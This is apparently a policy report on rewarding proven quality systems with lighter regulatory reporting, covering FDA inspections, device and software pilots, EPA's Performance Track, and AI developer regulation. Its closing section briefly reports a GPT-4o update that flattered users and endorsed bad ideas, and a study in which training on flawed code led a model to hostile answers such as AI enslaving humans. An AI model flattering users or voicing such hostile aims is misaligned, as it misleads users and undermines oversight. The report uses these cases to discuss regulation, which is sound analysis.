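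A failure also causes a shortage only when other manufacturers can't fill the gap. The same breakdown might cause a national shortage of an injection that two companies make but no shortage of a tablet that ten make. Brookings blames economic forces for the weak quality systems common among makers of low-cost generics. Low prices can also drive competitors out of the market, so weak quality systems and shortages would often occur together even where neither caused the other.

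### Whether inspection results predict recalls and shortages

Studies of inspections can use much larger samples, because FDA has classified thousands of inspections. The clearest evidence concerns medical devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, found that inspection results reliably predicted later recalls. Their data covered 4,767 inspection results and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

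Inspection results became less reliable when the same investigator kept returning. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reported that the risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher when an investigator inspected a company for the second time and 57 per cent higher after the third visit. An investigator who knows the staff may inspect less thoroughly. INFORMS estimated that rotating investigators would reduce device recalls by about 100 a year, or 20 per cent.

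FDA's maturity assessors could have the same problem, because they get to know a factory's staff. If FDA ever made relief depend on repeat assessments, it could cheaply guard against this by sending different assessors each time.

Studies of drug shortages seem at first to conflict. In 2016 GAO, the congressional auditor, linked bad inspection results to more shortages. A 2021 study by Vizient, the hospital purchasing company, also found shortages more likely at factories with many violations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASHP*. But Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, found the opposite in 20 years of inspection data. A rating of "voluntary action indicated" (VAI) made a shortage in the next 12 months 77.2 per cent less likely, and a rating of "official action indicated" (OAI) made one 96.4 per cent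 less likely, according to *Study* (2025), an account by Gies Business, the lead author's business school.

The findings can be reconciled. A badly run factory is more likely both to fail its inspection and to run short, but once it fails, it has to fix its problems, which makes a shortage less likely than if it had not been inspected. To separate the effect of failing an inspection from the effect of bad management, Wang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the inspection result but has no other connection with shortages. The inspector's strictness might serve, for instance, if FDA assigned inspectors at random. Effects as large as 96 per cent warrant some caution, because they depend on the variable having no other connection with shortages.

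Inspections seem to prompt repairs, so the study is evidence for inspecting factories that already have lighter reporting, but is no argument for giving lighter reporting to OAI factories.

#### What an acceptable classification leaves out

Inspection classifications are too coarse to identify the best factories. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections in fiscal 2025, including 61 by foreign partners. The results were 22 per cent NAI, 60 per cent VAI and 18 per cent OAI. A rule that allowed both NAI and VAI would have accepted 82 per cent of the inspected sites.

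An acceptable record can also go out of date. A study led by Emily Cuddy of Duke University found that factories' compliance tended to be worse the longer they had gone without an inspection, RAPS reported.

FDA has also analysed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a factory. By May 2026 it had declined to approve 28 per cent of them as submitted, and 43 per cent of those refusals were due to factory problems. In more than half of the factory cases, the site was already classified as OAI or on course to be. Those cases are circular evidence, because FDA refuses approval on account of the classification. The remaining cases are more informative. Most followed a bad inspection during the review, so the factory had no known serious problem when the company applied. One of the three common faults behind these refusals was a weak quality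 unit, and FDA's examples include changes that the unit never approved.

FDA does not say how many factories with acceptable records passed their new inspections, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of them failed.

A single serious failure would not settle the question either. In 2023, trouble at a factory in India led to a US shortage of cancer drugs, according to a *Washington Post* article cited by FDA. If that factory's previous inspection had gone well, the case would show that a serious failure can follow a good inspection, but not how often this happens.

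### FDA's quality metrics

FDA's July 2015 draft guidance on quality metrics aimed partly to better predict shortages from factories' own figures, according to ISPE. But FDA struggled to compare the figures because companies, and sometimes sites within one company, defined "batch", "lot" and "rejection" differently, according to *Moving Quality to the Forefront Brings Measurable Results* in Pharma's Almanac. In November 2016, the agency switched to a voluntary first phase, revised the definitions and asked for fewer types of data.

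Voluntarily reported quality data are a poor basis for predicting failures, because the factories most likely to fail have the least reason to report. No published study seems to have tested whether FDA's proposed metrics predict recalls or shortages.

That gap also weakens the evidence from the St. Gallen survey. Fellows and colleagues wrote only that performance measures like theirs "may be predictive" of quality failures and shortages. A factory's practices are weakly linked to its delivery score, and the delivery score may or may not be linked to failures. Neither the practices nor the score has a known link to how well the factory makes changes.

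### A study that would test the link

The missing study would follow notification-only changes, which companies put into use without prior approval, at factories with high and low maturity scores. It could work like this:

1. Assessors score the factories before the changes take place, so that later successes and failures cannot influence the scores.
2. Researchers draw a random sample of notification-only changes from each factory's log. They compare changes of similar risk to similar products, because a factory that makes only simple tablets will have fewer problems than one that makes sterile injections.
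3. A year after each change, experts who don't know the factory's score read the file, the later batch results and any complaints. Where something looks doubtful, they test stored samples.
4. The researchers count the flaws that the company caught separately from those it missed.

The last step matters because good factories look harder for their own mistakes. Suppose a mature factory makes ten flawed changes and catches and reverses nine, while an immature one makes 20 and catches four. If researchers only asked each factory how many changes it had reversed, the mature one would look worse, with nine reversals to four, even though it missed one flaw and the immature one missed 16.

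The study would have to be large. If companies miss a flaw in 2 per cent of changes at low-scoring factories and 1 per cent at high-scoring ones, researchers would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Changes at the same factory also tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 changes per factory, even slight clustering (an intraclass correlation of 0.01) would double the number of changes needed. The study would then need about 46 factories in each group, or 92 in all, whereas FDA's prototype programme will have scored 27 at most.

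Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether prior review was still useful at the better factories. To find out, FDA could try a shadow review, in which reviewers read a random sample of files for notification-only changes as if the company had asked for permission, and record which changes they would have stopped. If they would have stopped many at low-scoring factories and almost none at high-scoring ones, FDA would have a good reason to use the scores. If they would have stopped almost none at either, FDA could ease reporting for that kind of change without scoring factories.

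FDA could start with records it already has. It receives the CBE supplements for drugs made at the factories it has scored since 2024, so it could compare how often it objected to supplements from high- and low-scoring factories without any new inspections. It could also count field alert reports, which companies must file within three working days of learning about a significant quality problem. FDA received 4,059 initial reports in fiscal 2025, but 35 per cent mainly concerned packaging and many others probably had nothing to do with a recent change, so someone would have to trace each report to its cause.

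## Programmes that gave companies relief for proven processes

Outside drug manufacturing, US agencies have more directly rewarded good management with lighter regulation. FDA's device centre offers quicker reviews to factories that let outside appraisers study how they work. It also spent five years trying to certify software developers so that it could review less of what they made. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced inspections and paperwork for sites that promised to do more for the environment than the law required.

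### Quicker reviews for device factories

In 2011 FDA started the Case for Quality initiative because it thought the device industry concentrated on compliance at the expense of quality. It later chose an appraisal method, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which the US Department of Defense had used for years to manage suppliers, and began a pilot in January 2018. The main account of the pilot is CMMI Institute's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results*, with figures to June 2019. The institute also ran the appraisals, so its account of them is not independent.

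Before the pilot, FDA asked other users of CMMI what had gone wrong. When organisations had to reach a set level to earn a benefit, they treated the level as one more compliance rule and adopted practices they could not keep up. A pass mark for drug factories' maturity scores could cause the same problem. FDA set no pass mark for devices, so a site with a low score could keep the relief. A site qualified if it had an NAI or VAI classification, or a comparable result from an international audit scheme, within the past five years. It then had to host an appraisal every year, send FDA data every quarter and work on its weaknesses.

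Two or more appraisers spent about five days at a site, watching people work and interviewing them. They covered 11 of the model's 25 areas, including version and change control. FDA kept the questions secret to see each site as it normally was. To cut costs, a company could later put one of its own trained employees on the team, under the lead appraiser, which made the appraisal less independent.

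FDA left risk management out of the appraisal, reasoning that the sites had good records and that it already saw their risk assessments when it reviewed products. Leaving it out seems a mistake in a programme meant to speed up changes. The drug factories that FDA scored in 2024 also had acceptable records, but risk management was their lowest-scoring topic among those published.

#### The relief and the results

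Pacemakers are high-risk devices that need FDA's premarket approval, so a company that wants to solder them by machine instead of by hand normally has to notify FDA 30 days before making the change. The notice works much like a CBE-30 supplement. If FDA finds the notice inadequate, the company must submit a fuller supplement and wait longer. In the pilot, the company could use a shorter form, and FDA aimed to answer within a week. FDA also promised quicker reviews when production moved to another site.

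| Type of change | Ordinary review period | Pilot target | Pilot result | Target since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing change | 30 days | 5 business days | Average of 7 business days for 98 notices; 66 per cent took less than 5 | 10 calendar days |
| Move to another site | 180 days | 10 business days | 95, 23 and 13 days for the only three requests | 25 calendar days |

FDA also stopped routine inspections of participating sites and waived some preapproval inspections. RAPS's *CDRH’s Case for Quality Pilot Gains Momentum* reported that FDA waived dozens of inspections in the first year. FDA still inspected sites when it saw signs of trouble.

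The reviews clearly became faster, but the evidence that devices improved is weaker. Companies reported fewer defects and more production, and the CMMI Institute calculated that 882 high-risk patients had received devices because reviews were three weeks shorter. More than half of the notified changes were meant to improve quality, directly or indirectly. The companies supplied most of these figures, and the institute did not compare them with data from factories outside the pilot.

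The before-and-after scores are also inconclusive. Only 11 of the 51 appraisals were repeats, and a site could change which areas were appraised the second time. FDA's first form for collecting performance data confused participants, including the appraisers, so FDA let each site choose its own measures. The sites then sent more useful data, but nobody could compare one site with another.

FDA by mistake didn't tell its inspectors that two sites were participating, so they inspected them anyway and found nothing to object to. Three inspections prompted by possible safety problems also found no violations. These results are reassuring, but five inspections are too few to show much. If one site in five had been breaking the rules, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that all five inspections found nothing.

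#### The permanent programme

The pilot became the Voluntary Improvement Program (VIP). FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) sets out its current terms. ISACA administers the appraisals and certifies the appraisers, and the manufacturer pays. The appraisers don't judge compliance, but FDA receives the score for each area along with the firm's name and location. There is no pass mark, so a site can still be candid.

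FDA no longer promises to skip routine inspections. It says only that it may consider an appraisal when deciding where to send inspectors. The faster reviews also depend on whether FDA has the staff, and it can always take the full review period.

The shorter form for manufacturing changes sensibly lets an appraisal replace evidence about the factory, but not evidence about the change itself. The pacemaker company need not describe its procedures for approving changes or explain how it will monitor the new soldering process, because the appraisers have looked at how the site handles such things. It still summarises the study showing that the change works.

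One item on FDA's list of possible omissions doesn't fit that division. A company that switches to a new component or raw material can leave out the description of how it tested the material. An appraiser who spends a week at a well-run factory can't evaluate a material that arrives six months later. The contaminated solvent in the valsartan case is a good reason to keep asking companies to describe those tests.

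FDA (2023) expected about 400 sites a year to take part, almost nine times the number active in the pilot. The web page for FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* was last updated with the 2023 guidance, and the detailed results still come from the pilot. MDIC, the public-private partnership through which FDA runs the programme, has since tried the same kind of appraisal on manufacturers with compliance gaps. MDIC's *ASC Program Pilot Study* describes early improvements in their processes and products. Factories with problems may have more to gain from an appraisal than those that already qualify for relief.

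### Certifying software developers

A developer may want to update a medical app every few weeks, which makes a full review of each version impractical. In 2017 FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could assess the developer thoroughly and each product more lightly. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, FDA planned to assess the developer's "organizational excellence", decide whether a product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and then check how the product performed in use. For some products, certification would have replaced prior review, which goes well beyond anything in VIP.

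FDA's own staff appraised the developers, in person and remotely. They looked at 12 elements, including leadership, risk management, change control and testing. Only nine companies took part, partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more respondents the same questions.

None of the nine companies got relief during the pilot. Every product went through the ordinary review while FDA tested whether mock applications built around an appraisal would have given reviewers enough information to make a decision. FDA gave its conclusions in the closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

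#### What FDA could not measure

FDA began without fixed criteria because it did not want to narrow the design too early. The appraisals produced results too vague to support regulatory decisions. FDA collected 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of faulty updates). The companies worked so differently that FDA struggled to turn their information into one consistent method.

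A count of rollbacks is as hard to interpret as a drug factory's count of reversed changes, because careful developers notice more of their own faults. FDA learned that figures on how well a process worked were more informative than the written procedure alone. But in its tests, FDA compared two ways of informing a reviewer and did not track products in use to see whether highly rated developers had fewer failures.

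Reviewers could use the result if it came as a plain statement that FDA had certified the developer, provided nobody expected them to look further, or as a full report that they could study alongside the product. A short summary left them with more questions than answers. A drug reviewer who received only a factory's maturity score of 3.8 might have the same trouble.

FDA concluded that an appraisal could reduce the review of individual products but not replace all of it. For moderate-risk devices in general, an appraisal could not replace checks of a product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. FDA had hoped to identify low-risk products for which an appraisal would be enough, but decided that this needed more work. Its conclusion was close to the division of work in VIP's shorter form, where an appraisal covers what all of a company's products share and reviewers still look at each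 product.

#### What FDA lacked the power to do

The pilot had to work within the basic framework for device regulation that Congress created in 1976. FDA limited formal use of the new approach to the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device that pose a low or moderate risk. Few of the nine companies' products were suitable for it.

Under that pathway, FDA also could not confine the pilot's consequences to the companies that had volunteered. Suppose one of the nine had won De Novo approval for an app that detects irregular heartbeats, on condition that it kept reporting the pilot's indicators to FDA. The same condition would have applied to every later app that relied on its similarity to the first, including apps from developers that had never joined the pilot. FDA also could not test the idea on enough products or make participants supply more information than the law already required.

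FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and said that such a programme would need new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* also describes the original plan as unfeasible. Even with legislation, FDA would still have needed a reliable way to tell an excellent developer from an ordinary one.

### EPA's Performance Track

EPA launched its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 and regarded it as the flagship of its voluntary programmes. The programme admitted 783 facilities over nine years, from chemical plants to post offices. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) examined whether these facilities were the "top performers" that EPA said they were. Their findings were critical, although EPA paid for part of the research.

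A facility had to show four things:

- **A management system.** It needed an organised way of meeting environmental rules and improving its performance. Until 2004 it could audit this system itself.
- **A clean record.** The owner or operator could have no criminal conviction for an environmental offence in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three.
- **Improvements beyond the law.** It reported two past achievements and made four commitments for the future, with lower requirements for small sites. It largely chose its own goals.
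- **Community outreach.** It explained how it kept local people informed and dealt with their concerns.

EPA and a contractor assessed each applicant from a 29-page application, without visiting the site. They helped many applicants correct their forms, and EPA admitted 75 per cent of all applicants. In 2003, officials visited 24 members and found substandard management systems at 15. EPA then required an independent audit, and such problems became less common.

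In return, EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections and let them report some air pollution less often. Members that produced a lot of hazardous waste could store it for two or sometimes three times the usual period. EPA estimated in 2004 that the special treatment saved the average member about $1,350 a year. In a 2006 survey of members' reasons for joining, regulatory relief ranked last of 12. Members also got a flag, a logo and a chance to win awards.

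#### Whether members performed better

The evidence on members' performance is mixed, and depends a good deal on the comparison:

| Comparison | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members and applicants that did not get in | Members released fewer toxic chemicals, by about 3 million pounds on average in two of three analyses | Says nothing about facilities that never applied |
| Members and the average for their industry | 22 of 27 released less, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records | Small sample; does not show how much better |
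| Members and all facilities that report toxic releases, ranked by estimated health risk | 64 per cent of 129 members were in the riskier half | Not adjusted for size or industry |

EPA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, made the second comparison. EPA took the result as proof that members led their peers, but Coglianese and Nash replied that a facility can beat the average without being a top performer. More worryingly, 13 of the 35 members (37 per cent) had more compliance problems than their industry's average, and EPA was encouraging inspectors to visit them less. The third comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a large, well-run chemical plant near a city will rank as riskier than a small workshop.

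Coglianese and Nash also compared five members with five similar facilities that had never applied, and surveyed facilities in four industries. Members differed most from other facilities in their readiness to deal with government and community groups. The programme attracted these "extroverts", which were not necessarily leaders. FDA's maturity programme for drug factories is also voluntary, so it may attract extroverts too.

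EPA credited the programme with large savings in water, greenhouse gases and waste. But members often chose goals that also saved them money, such as using less water or energy, and they might have pursued these anyway. EPA never showed that members improved faster than other facilities. The Inspector General found that only two of 30 members had met all their commitments. EPA said many commitments were deliberately ambitious and pointed out that members had met more than half of the total. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, an article in The Regulatory Review, that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success".

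The evaluations show that EPA claimed far more about Performance Track's members than its screening could establish, but not that the programme harmed the environment.

#### Why EPA closed it

Environmental groups had criticised the programme since 2005, and in 2008 NBC and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* questioned whether members deserved their status. Lisa Jackson told the *Inquirer* that the programme was "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Six days later, Barack Obama announced that he would nominate her to run EPA.

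Jackson announced the end of the programme in March 2009, and EPA formally closed it two months later. Her official explanation was that EPA had developed it "in a different era". Coglianese and Nash think a staff shortage probably contributed. Some of EPA's regulatory offices had doubted whether it was worth designing special rules for so few sites. At least 15 states still ran similar programmes when Coglianese and Nash published their study.

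### How the three compare

| | Voluntary Improvement Program | Software precertification | Performance Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the measure | Trained appraisers use an established model, but relief does not depend on the score | No fixed criteria | Applicants describe themselves; EPA checks their legal record |
| Size of the relief | Reviews up to several months shorter, perhaps fewer inspections | None during the pilot | About $1,350 a year, plus publicity |
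| Legal basis | Existing law | Would need a new law | Existing law, some new rules and the states' cooperation |
| Removal of poor performers | FDA can suspend benefits or remove a site | Nothing to withdraw | Renewal every three years; EPA could also remove members |

#### The measure

The VIP pilot tested whether FDA could safely speed up reviews for sites that had acceptable records and were willing to be appraised. VIP has the best of the three measures but relies on it the least. A site with a poor score gets the same quick review as one with an excellent score, so the pilot could not show whether high scorers deserved more relief.

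Large users of toxic chemicals had to report their releases whether or not they joined Performance Track. EPA never used these reports to choose members, but outsiders could later use them to compare members with other facilities. FDA has no equally direct data on manufacturing changes that go wrong. Without data from factories outside a programme, an agency can describe its members' progress but cannot tell whether the programme has selected the right ones.

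#### The relief

The value of quicker reviews in VIP depends on what a site makes. One company in the pilot linked more than $15 million in sales to changes that FDA reviewed under the new system, while an appraisal cost less than $80,000. But 15 of the 46 active sites made no devices in the highest risk class, so they probably gained little from the faster reviews. One site left because the benefits were too limited.

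Performance Track's relief was too small to persuade many companies to change how they operated, but larger rewards would not necessarily have attracted more members. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" among EPA's voluntary programmes, where those offering greater rewards had lower participation. One likely reason is that an agency has to ask for more proof before it gives up more control, and fewer companies can or will provide it. The small number of early requests under ICH Q12 fits this pattern.

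#### The law

VIP fits within existing law because FDA still receives every notice and has chosen to answer sooner. Precertification would have removed some reviews that the law requires, which FDA could not do on its own authority. FDA can already move a drug change to a lighter reporting category under its rules on supplements, so it needs no new law to reward a good quality system in that way.

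Performance Track had a different legal weakness. EPA could change its own rules, but states carry out much of US environmental law. By 2006 only 15 states had agreed to make members a low priority for state inspections, and three of those limited the benefit to members of their own programmes. EPA discouraged the others by judging state agencies partly on how many inspections they carried out. Because the programme depended on EPA's own decisions, a new administrator could also end it within months.

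#### Removing poor performers

A device site can lose its VIP benefits if it misses appraisals, withholds data, misleads FDA or fails to resolve a safety problem. The listed grounds do not include a low score. All five sites that left the pilot withdrew. One was advised to do so because it kept postponing its appraisal.

EPA asked some Performance Track members to leave after visits revealed poor management systems, and it expelled those that failed to file annual reports on time. But it visited few members each year. In 2006 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, identified 14 members that appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times in three years.

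A workplace safety programme on which EPA modelled Performance Track had similar trouble. The congressional auditor found in 2009 that some sites stayed in the programme after they stopped meeting its standards, and that 12 per cent had injury or illness rates above their industry's average. Officials who have publicly praised a company as a model may be reluctant to admit they were wrong.

FDA's drug procedure has a firmer trigger for suspending lighter reporting because the trigger, an Official Action Indicated (OAI) classification, comes from an inspection and not from the staff who granted the relief. This works only if inspectors keep visiting. The device pilot stopped routine visits to its members, which would have removed the most likely way of discovering that a site no longer deserved membership.

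## What the drug model offers for regulating AI developers

AI developers keep changing their models after release by retraining them, connecting them to new tools and adjusting the safeguards against misuse. A developer whose safety processes have proved reliable might deserve lighter duties for such changes, for the same reasons that apply to drug makers. But regulators can only lighten duties that already exist, and as of December 2026 hardly any law requires AI developers to get permission before changing a model.

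### What developers already owe

The European Union has the most comprehensive rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and adds duties for the most advanced ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

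Developers that sign the code get lighter scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers have to prove compliance in some other way and may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission expects to need more detail from them about modifications in particular. This is the closest current AI law comes to lighter reporting of changes, but a company qualifies by promising to follow the code, before anyone has checked that its safety processes work, and it can withdraw its signature at any time.

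The code contains a second kind of relief, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that their developers need not publish summaries of their safety reports. They also need not bring in outside evaluators. This relief depends on the model, not on the developer's record. The comparison between models resembles the one a drug company makes between its product before and after a change.

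California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares the law's main duties with those in the EU code's safety chapter.

| What the duty attaches to | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Keep a safety framework, make specific people responsible for risk, and give them enough staff, money and computing power | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
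| Each model | Assess its risks throughout its life and report on them to the EU's AI Office | Publish a report on release |
| A change | Repeat the assessment before releasing a change that seriously undermines the last one | Publish a new report for a substantially modified model; publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with reasons |

The duties in the first row are closest to those of a pharmaceutical quality system (PQS). The code requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Neither set of rules in the last row makes the developer wait for approval. The developer also decides whether a change is big enough to count, much as a drug company first classifies its own changes.

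US federal policy is less settled. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a board committee read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They have until 31 December to hire the auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). According to a brief news summary by AiSeek, *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), the administration made incident reporting mandatory in October without specifying the penalties.

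Congress is considering three bills that would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
- The **SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before release and also before the company used them internally.
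- The **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

All three would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of them that would ease the duties of a developer with a good record. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July did vary its requirements, but by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

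### California's attempt to reward certified developers

The clearest proposal to reward good safety processes was California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In the first version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practice. Certification at the time of the harm would have been a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence would have protected both the developer and businesses that used the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

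Each private body would also have decided how long a certificate lasted and how big an update had to be before the developer needed a new one. In effect, each body would have written its own version of FDA's reporting categories.

Supporters of SB 813 argued that AI changes too quickly for an ordinary agency to keep up. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that independent specialists could keep the standards up to date while remaining accountable to government. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, has since made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, its co-founder Andrew Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Fathom had an interest in SB 813 because it hoped to become one of the certifiers.

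Critics attacked the legal protection most. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards. They argued that victims shouldn't lose their right to sue if the standards were bad. The committee's own analysis warned that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, and that a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. Business groups had different objections. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to use established standards bodies, and the California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "significant harm" were too vague.

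Supporters have a good point about speed, but critics seem right about the reward. Lighter reporting spares a drug company a wait while leaving it responsible if the change goes wrong. The first version of SB 813 would have removed much of that responsibility for AI developers, and it is one of the main reasons a company has to check its changes carefully. In comments on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that liability "with no blanket safe harbor" is what would give the framework's other duties consequences.

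McNerney first agreed that certifiers would assess specific models instead of companies, and that certification would create only a presumption of due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By July 2026 the bill contained a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This division is nearly the same as that between CGMP and quality management maturity (QMM).

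The California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither standard. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. Developers may pay their auditors, but not on terms that depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. California will therefore have a way to produce evidence about developers' internal controls, but developers that do well will get little reward. FDA's QMM programme ended up in much the same position.

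#### The strict half of the drug model

Other writers have used drug regulation to argue for stricter rules. In 2023, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on FDA's methods to propose approval stages for advanced models, in which developers would have to prove safety. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" in an essay quoted by the Assembly committee. He drew mainly on aviation regulation and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models.

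These proposals concern the approval of new products. Drug regulators required approval for decades before they discussed who could skip parts of the process, and AI regulators are still deciding whether to require it at all. If Congress passed something like MONITOR, however, regulators would immediately have to decide how to handle changes to approved products. A developer that had to wait for approval of every update might delay a fix for a dangerous fault, just as drug companies put off improving their factories.

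### A binding minimum standard

Lighter reporting for drugs starts from current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), which every factory must meet. The AI Act gives the EU a similar minimum for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The minimum in the EU's code of practice also rises over time, as it does in CGMP because of the word "current". Signatories to the code accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

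SB 53 binds developers more weakly, because each one writes the framework it must follow. Birch Manufacturing, the invented tablet maker, would be in the same position if it wrote its own manufacturing rules and FDA checked only that it followed them. A developer could comply fully by promising little, while a more ambitious one could break the law by falling slightly short of its promises, so full compliance would be poor evidence that a developer deserved relief. The SAFE AI Act would fix this by having the government set the standards, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

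### A list of changes sorted by risk

No AI law sorts model changes into reporting routes as FDA's rules do for drugs. The EU code and SB 53 each have essentially one threshold, and the developer judges whether a change crosses it. A fuller list for Rowan, an invented AI developer, might look like this:

| Change | Possible duty | Nearest drug route |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same model on more servers | Keep an internal record | No report |
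| Retraining the model to give shorter answers | Send the regulator test results on the day of release | CBE-0 supplement |
| Letting the model spend users' money | Notify the regulator 30 days ahead | CBE-30 supplement |
| Replacing the model with a much more capable one | Wait for approval | Prior approval supplement |

FDA already allows planned changes of this kind for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan works like a comparability protocol for a drug. It suits a device with a narrow purpose, such as finding tumours on scans, because the manufacturer can retrain the software and count how many tumours it misses.

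Changes to a general-purpose model are much harder to sort this way, because a small change can have effects that nobody thought to check for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that its usual tests and a trial with some users had gone well. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. The impurity that led to the valsartan recall was missed for a similar reason, since nobody was testing for it.

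The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code, and about a fifth of its answers were hostile or dangerous, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Extra training on code would look like a minor change on the list above.

These cases weaken the argument for lighter reporting, which depends on the company understanding its product. Under ICH Q12, Alder Pharma could ask for lighter reporting of changes to blend time because its studies had shown how blending affects the tablets. AI developers have no comparable evidence for most kinds of retraining, so categories based only on the type of change will sometimes be wrong. It would be safer to consider test results too, so that even a minor change would move to a stricter route if the model's behaviour shifted on a broad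 set of tests. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule is a start, though it can only cover what the tests measure.

A change to an AI model can be easier to reverse than a change to a drug. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o for everyone within days, while a drug company cannot recall tablets that patients have already swallowed. This is a good reason to let developers make changes quickly and report them promptly. Reversal doesn't help when a developer has let people download the model, because they can keep the faulty version, or when the model does serious damage before anyone notices.

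### Evidence about the developer

Regulators will soon have more evidence about how developers manage risk, from the auditors hired under the White House accord and perhaps from California's verification organisations. But they have no proof that good marks from such an auditor predict fewer harmful changes. The same proof is missing for drug factories, and FDA's attempt to certify software developers failed partly because it had no dependable measure.

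The small number of AI developers makes the gap harder to close. A study of drug factories would need dozens of them, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts "roughly five frontier labs". Five companies are too few to show statistically that a score works, especially if serious failures are rare. Each lab makes many changes, though, so researchers could compare changes instead of companies. A regulator could have experts review a random sample of changes, without knowing how the lab had rated them, and see how often the lab had missed something. That would test the lab's judgement directly, without a maturity score.

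Even good evidence would go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In July 2025 Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the seven companies, a C+. The experts graded six areas, including safety frameworks, and Anthropic's framework then included a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

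Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic kept a safety policy and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Its argument may be correct, and the change doesn't show that its testing or security got worse. But a regulator who relied on an assessment from the previous summer would have credited the company for a promise it no longer made.

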